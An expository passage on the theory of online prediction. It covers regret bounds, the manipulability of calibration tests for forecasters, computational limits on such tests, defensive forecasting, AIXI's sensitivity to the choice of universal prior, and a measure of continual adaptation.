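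A guarantee can also become useful sooner when an expert's knowledge is concentrated in a few rounds. The best expert in the earlier example was wrong 49% of the time, and the learner needed about 34,500 rounds to benefit from it. Another expert could have the same error rate by being certain and correct in 2% of rounds and guessing in the rest. If it reports a probability of one half when guessing, it loses on average 0.02 bits less per round than a fair coin, so a mixture of 1,000 experts offsets its 10 bits of regret after about 500 rounds.

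In some environments, every comparator is as bad as the baseline. For example, as far as anyone knows, no efficient method predicts the remote binary digits of $\pi$ better than a coin flip. This can happen when a learner is weaker than its environment, but it doesn't have to.

### What a poor record reveals

Even a guarantee no better than the baseline can be informative. If $R$ is the most regret that the guarantee allows, then every comparator $c$ satisfies

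$$L_T(c)\;\ge\;L_T-R$$

If Hedge combines 1,000 experts for a million rounds and its expected number of errors is 500,000, then every expert made at least about 498,140 errors, an error rate of 49.8%. Someone who knows only the learner's results can conclude that none of these experts is worth using, and that looking for a different kind of method would be better than choosing more carefully among them.

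One could look up the records of 1,000 experts, so the inference matters more when the class is too large to inspect, as with the traders in logical induction. But logical induction has no deadline for learning, so prices that have stayed near 50 cents for any finite time don't prove that no trader has found a pattern.

The inference also applies only to the rounds as they happened. A comparator followed from the start might still have done better, as always cooperating would have against Tit-for-Tat.

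### Forecasters who pass tests without knowing anything

The charge that an ignorant learner can satisfy the guarantee resembles a problem about testing forecasters. Someone claims to know the probability of rain each day, and a tester wants to find out whether this is true from the forecasts and the weather. One common test is calibration. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure it after $t$ days by the score

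$$C_t=\sum_p \frac{n_t(p)}{t}\,\big(\rho_t(p)-p\big)^2$$

Here $n_t(p)$ is the number of days on which the forecast was $p$, and $\rho_t(p)$ is the share of those days on which it rained. A calibrated forecaster's score tends to zero.

The survey also proves a slightly weaker version of their 1998 theorem about randomising forecasters by treating the test as a game against Nature. If Nature had to announce how it would randomise, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest multiple of $1/k$. The expected score would then be at most $1/k$. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster has a randomised strategy that does equally well without the announcement, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass the test.

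Calibration can favour the less informative of two forecasters. Suppose dry and rainy days alternate. Always forecasting a one-half chance of rain gives a calibration score of 0, while forecasting 0.1 before dry days and 0.9 before rainy ones gives a worse score of 0.01. Yet over 1,000 days the second forecaster has a total log loss of only 152 bits, compared with 1,000 for the first.

A tester can make the test stricter by checking calibration separately on days selected by a rule. Suppose two dry days always alternate with two rainy ones. A forecaster who always gives a one-half chance of rain is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so the forecaster fails the test on days selected by that rule. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that, for any countable list of rules, some randomising forecaster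 passes the test for every rule on every sequence of outcomes, even if the tester also separates the days by the range in which the forecast fell. The list can include every rule for selecting days by past outcomes that a computer can carry out.

This forecaster starts out ignorant, but to pass in the example, it must eventually learn to forecast rain after two dry days. So a standard that a learner can meet without prior knowledge may still require it to learn a great deal.

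In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result. Suppose a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who states the true probabilities has at least a $1-\varepsilon$ chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then some ignorant forecaster also has at least that chance of passing on every sequence.

A one-day test shows why. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the tester can fail a forecaster who gave rain a 4% chance if it then rains. But the tester can't fail anyone who said 50%, because the true chance might be 50%, and an honest forecaster would then fail half the time. An ignorant forecaster can therefore always pass by saying 50%. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, since the forecaster can treat it as a random mixture of known tests.

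The tester could instead fail anyone who loses more than half a bit a day. This would rule out ignorant forecasters on many sequences, but it would also fail someone who honestly forecasts a fair coin. Sandroni's condition requires the test to accept true probabilities even when they are useless for making decisions. The captain has no reason to be so lenient, and can judge a forecaster by total loss.

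Another solution is to make an assumption about the weather. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order of its outcomes. They construct a test that accepts correct forecasts of such data and that a false forecaster can't manipulate.

### Limits on the forecaster's computation

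Sandroni's ignorant forecaster may need enormous computing power, and *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) shows why this matters. Given a deterministic forecaster's program, a tester can build a sequence in which the forecaster gives each bit a probability of at most one half, much as in Putnam's diagonal argument. The forecaster therefore gives the first seven bits together a probability below 1%. If those seven bits occur, the test fails any forecaster who gave them a probability that low. Otherwise, the forecaster passes. A forecaster who states the true probabilities has at most a 1% chance of failing, but the forecaster whose program the tester used always fails on this sequence.

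The test needs somewhat more computation than the forecaster. Fortnow and Vohra extend it to a single test that defeats every forecaster within a given limit on computing time, once the sequence is long enough.

Another of their tests, which needs very little computation, treats the data as a number followed by a list of possible prime factors. If the list is correct, the test fails any forecaster who gave it a probability below $\varepsilon$ after seeing the number. Again, a forecaster with the true probabilities rarely fails. To pass on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster must give the correct factors of any number a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, anyone could then factor the number by drawing about 100 random lists from the forecasts and checking each one. To pass a third test, an ignorant forecaster must solve PSPACE-hard problems, which are at least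 as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's forecaster needs resources that "beggar belief".

So it isn't true that a learner with limited computing power can satisfy any reasonable standard while knowing nothing. But this also limits what we can promise it. As with the agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, a general guarantee has to be relative to a class that needs less computation than the learner does.

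Passing an infinite list of tests raises other problems. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) shows that a randomising forecaster must compute its forecasts with ever greater accuracy, because any method that always rounds to the same precision fails some test. V'yugin (2008), in *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences*, proves that universal forecasting fails against the class of all computationally efficient rules based on outcomes and forecasts.

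### Forecasting by correcting past mistakes

Defensive forecasting is a simple way to pass many of these tests. *Predictions as statements and decisions* describes it as a game in which a sceptic bets against the forecasts. If the sceptic must reveal each round's bet before the forecast, the forecaster can keep the sceptic's capital from growing, whatever the outcome.

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, start with a forecaster who wants the average forecast of a series of bits to match the average outcome. Let $S$ be the sum of past outcomes minus the sum of past forecasts. If the next forecast is $p$ and the outcome is $y$, then $S^2$ changes by

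$$2S(y-p)+(y-p)^2$$

The forecaster chooses $p=1$ if $S$ is positive and $p=0$ otherwise, so the first term is never positive. The second term is at most 1, so $S^2$ is at most $T$ after $T$ rounds. The two averages therefore differ by at most $1/\sqrt T$. In fact, this method repeats the last outcome, so the averages differ by at most $1/T$. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, it is wrong in 999 of the first 1,000 rounds and still meets its target.

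In another of their examples, the forecaster ignores the outcomes. Each day it must name a temperature, and the actual temperature must be at or below the named one on 90% of days. It can meet this target by naming an impossibly high temperature on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth.

A stricter test can rule out this trick by requiring the 90% to hold separately on days with high and low forecasts. Perdomo and Recht give a defensive method for this test too. They randomise between two nearby values and assume that the outcomes aren't too concentrated at any single value. Their approach also makes it easy to combine standards, such as being calibrated and nearly matching the best linear rule.

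They defend these methods conditionally. They stress that predictions with low regret are only as good as the comparators, and that nobody can guarantee in advance that the comparators will fit the data. But they argue that if prediction is possible, "good prediction is merely a matter of diligent bookkeeping". This is right if "possible" means possible for some member of the comparator class. In that case, a learner's initial ignorance is no objection to these methods if the standard is demanding and the class contains a good comparator.

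The same analysis also gives a guarantee for new cases if the data are independent draws from one distribution. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 predictors, a defensive method for squared loss has an expected loss on a new case within about 0.0007 of the best predictor's.

### A universal class and its priors

Including almost every environment in a class, to avoid having to justify a narrower one, still leaves a prior to choose. AIXI's class is nearly that broad, and its prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. The length of a program depends on the universal Turing machine that runs it, much as it would depend on the programming language. For prediction, changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound on errors. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of machine can completely change how AIXI acts.

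They construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however foolish. Take an ordinary universal mixture of environments and add one more environment, which behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, the added environment gives it a reward of 0 forever. Let this environment have weight $1/2$ and the ordinary mixture weight $\varepsilon/2$. As long as the agent follows the policy, both predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative weights. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent expects a deviation to earn at most

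$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

It therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects to earn more than $\varepsilon$ by doing so.

Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy predicts only every third bit correctly. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent expects at most about 0.09 from deviating, so it follows the policy and averages 0.33, although random guessing would earn 0.5. Yet its prior predicts almost as well as the ordinary mixture. The mixture has a weight of 0.05 in the prior, so the prior's log loss is never more than about 4.3 bits higher. This can happen even when the true environment is in the class. The agent correctly learns what its own actions lead to, but never finds out what other actions would have earned.

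This problem doesn't arise in two special cases. An agent that cares only about the next reward isn't deterred by a threat of later punishment. And an agent that can always recover from its mistakes, and that looks further and further ahead, approaches the best possible results in certain standard environments.

Other priors cause different failures. Leike and Hutter construct an *indifference prior* for an agent that cares about only the first $m$ rounds. Each environment's program starts with a string of $m$ bits that scrambles the agent's actions, and all strings have equal weight, so every action looks equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a *Gödel prior*, which prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computation, from taking any action.

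A standard that doesn't depend on a prior may be too weak. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is, even one that does nothing, when the class contains all computable environments. If two policies first choose different actions after some history, a computable environment can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 forever to the first policy and 0 forever to the second. Another can do the reverse, so neither policy does at least as well as the other in every environment.

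This test is empty in the strongest sense, because every policy passes it. Regret bounds are more demanding. For example, a learner that always follows the same expert violates Hedge's bound whenever another expert does much better.

A more careful choice of machine might rule out the worst priors. One proposal requires that the chosen machine and some reference machine can simulate each other with short programs. But someone still has to choose the reference machine, and a dogmatic prior for a simple policy can meet the requirement.

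Adding exploration helps more. An agent called BayesExp explores enough that its average shortfall from the best available value tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. But it may explore even when it expects this to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Like the learner with the fatal first move, it can also meet the standard by falling into a trap and losing almost everything, because even the best policy still available earns little there.

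### A world larger than every agent

Lewandowski and colleagues instead ask how well an agent keeps adapting. Their agent is a finite part of a larger world, and they prove that, for the agent, the rest of that world is a process with infinitely many possible states, which it can only partly observe.

They measure continual adaptation by what they call *interactivity*. Let $b_{\text{past}}$ be the agent's inputs and outputs so far and $b_{\text{future}}$ those over the next $T$ steps. Write $K(x)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and $K(x\mid y)$ for the length when the program can also read $y$. Interactivity is then

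$$K(b_{\text{future}})-K(b_{\text{future}}\mid b_{\text{past}})$$

An agent that always repeats one action has low interactivity because its future is simple. An agent that chooses actions by coin flip also has low interactivity, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. High interactivity requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible interactivity grows roughly in proportion to the agent's capacity.

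No program can compute $K$ in general, so in practice they use prediction errors. They compare a predictor that keeps learning with a copy frozen at its current settings, and add up the differences in squared error:

$$\sum_k\left(\delta_{k,\text{frozen}}^2-\delta_{k,\text{learning}}^2\right)$$

This measure is also relative, since it equals the negative of the learner's regret against a single comparator, its own frozen copy. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this measure. For the predictor, this almost follows from the definition, since a predictor that stops learning is identical to its frozen copy and scores zero. An agent can also raise its score by seeking out experiences that its frozen copy would predict badly, much as a learner can lower its external regret by making every action do badly.

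In the experiments, the agent observes only its own actions, which are lists of 1,000 numbers. One neural network chooses the actions, and a linear predictor learns to anticipate them. With a standard nonlinear network, interactivity soon collapses and the actions show no predictable structure. A deep linear network sustains interactivity by producing slowly changing waves, which the predictor can follow only if it keeps learning. Adding layers to the linear network raises interactivity considerably, while widening the layers helps only a little. These results compare how well different networks keep adapting, but they don't show how much reward an adapting agent would earn in a world larger than itself, since the agent had no outside world.

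### Comparators that keep adapting

Regret bounds can also account for adaptation if the comparators change over time, like the one-switch comparators in the earlier example of a planned payoff sequence. Low regret against such comparators shows that the learner kept up as the best action changed.

The choice of comparison class can decide whether a relative guarantee is better than the baseline. Suppose a coin lands heads 100 times, then tails 100 times, and so on for 1,000 flips. The best fixed bias is one half, which loses 1,000 bits, so a guarantee relative to fixed biases is no better than the baseline. Now suppose the class contains every plan that predicts heads or tails with certainty and changes sides at most nine times. One of these plans is right on every flip. A learner that gives them all equal initial weight loses only about 72 bits, even though it doesn't know in advance when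 the changes will come.

As in the payoff example, the learner loses more when the class allows more changes. If the plans may change sides up to 100 times, the learner loses about 465 bits on the same coin. If they may change after any flip, the class contains every possible sequence, and the learner loses 1,000 bits whatever happens, the same as if it had predicted a fair coin throughout.
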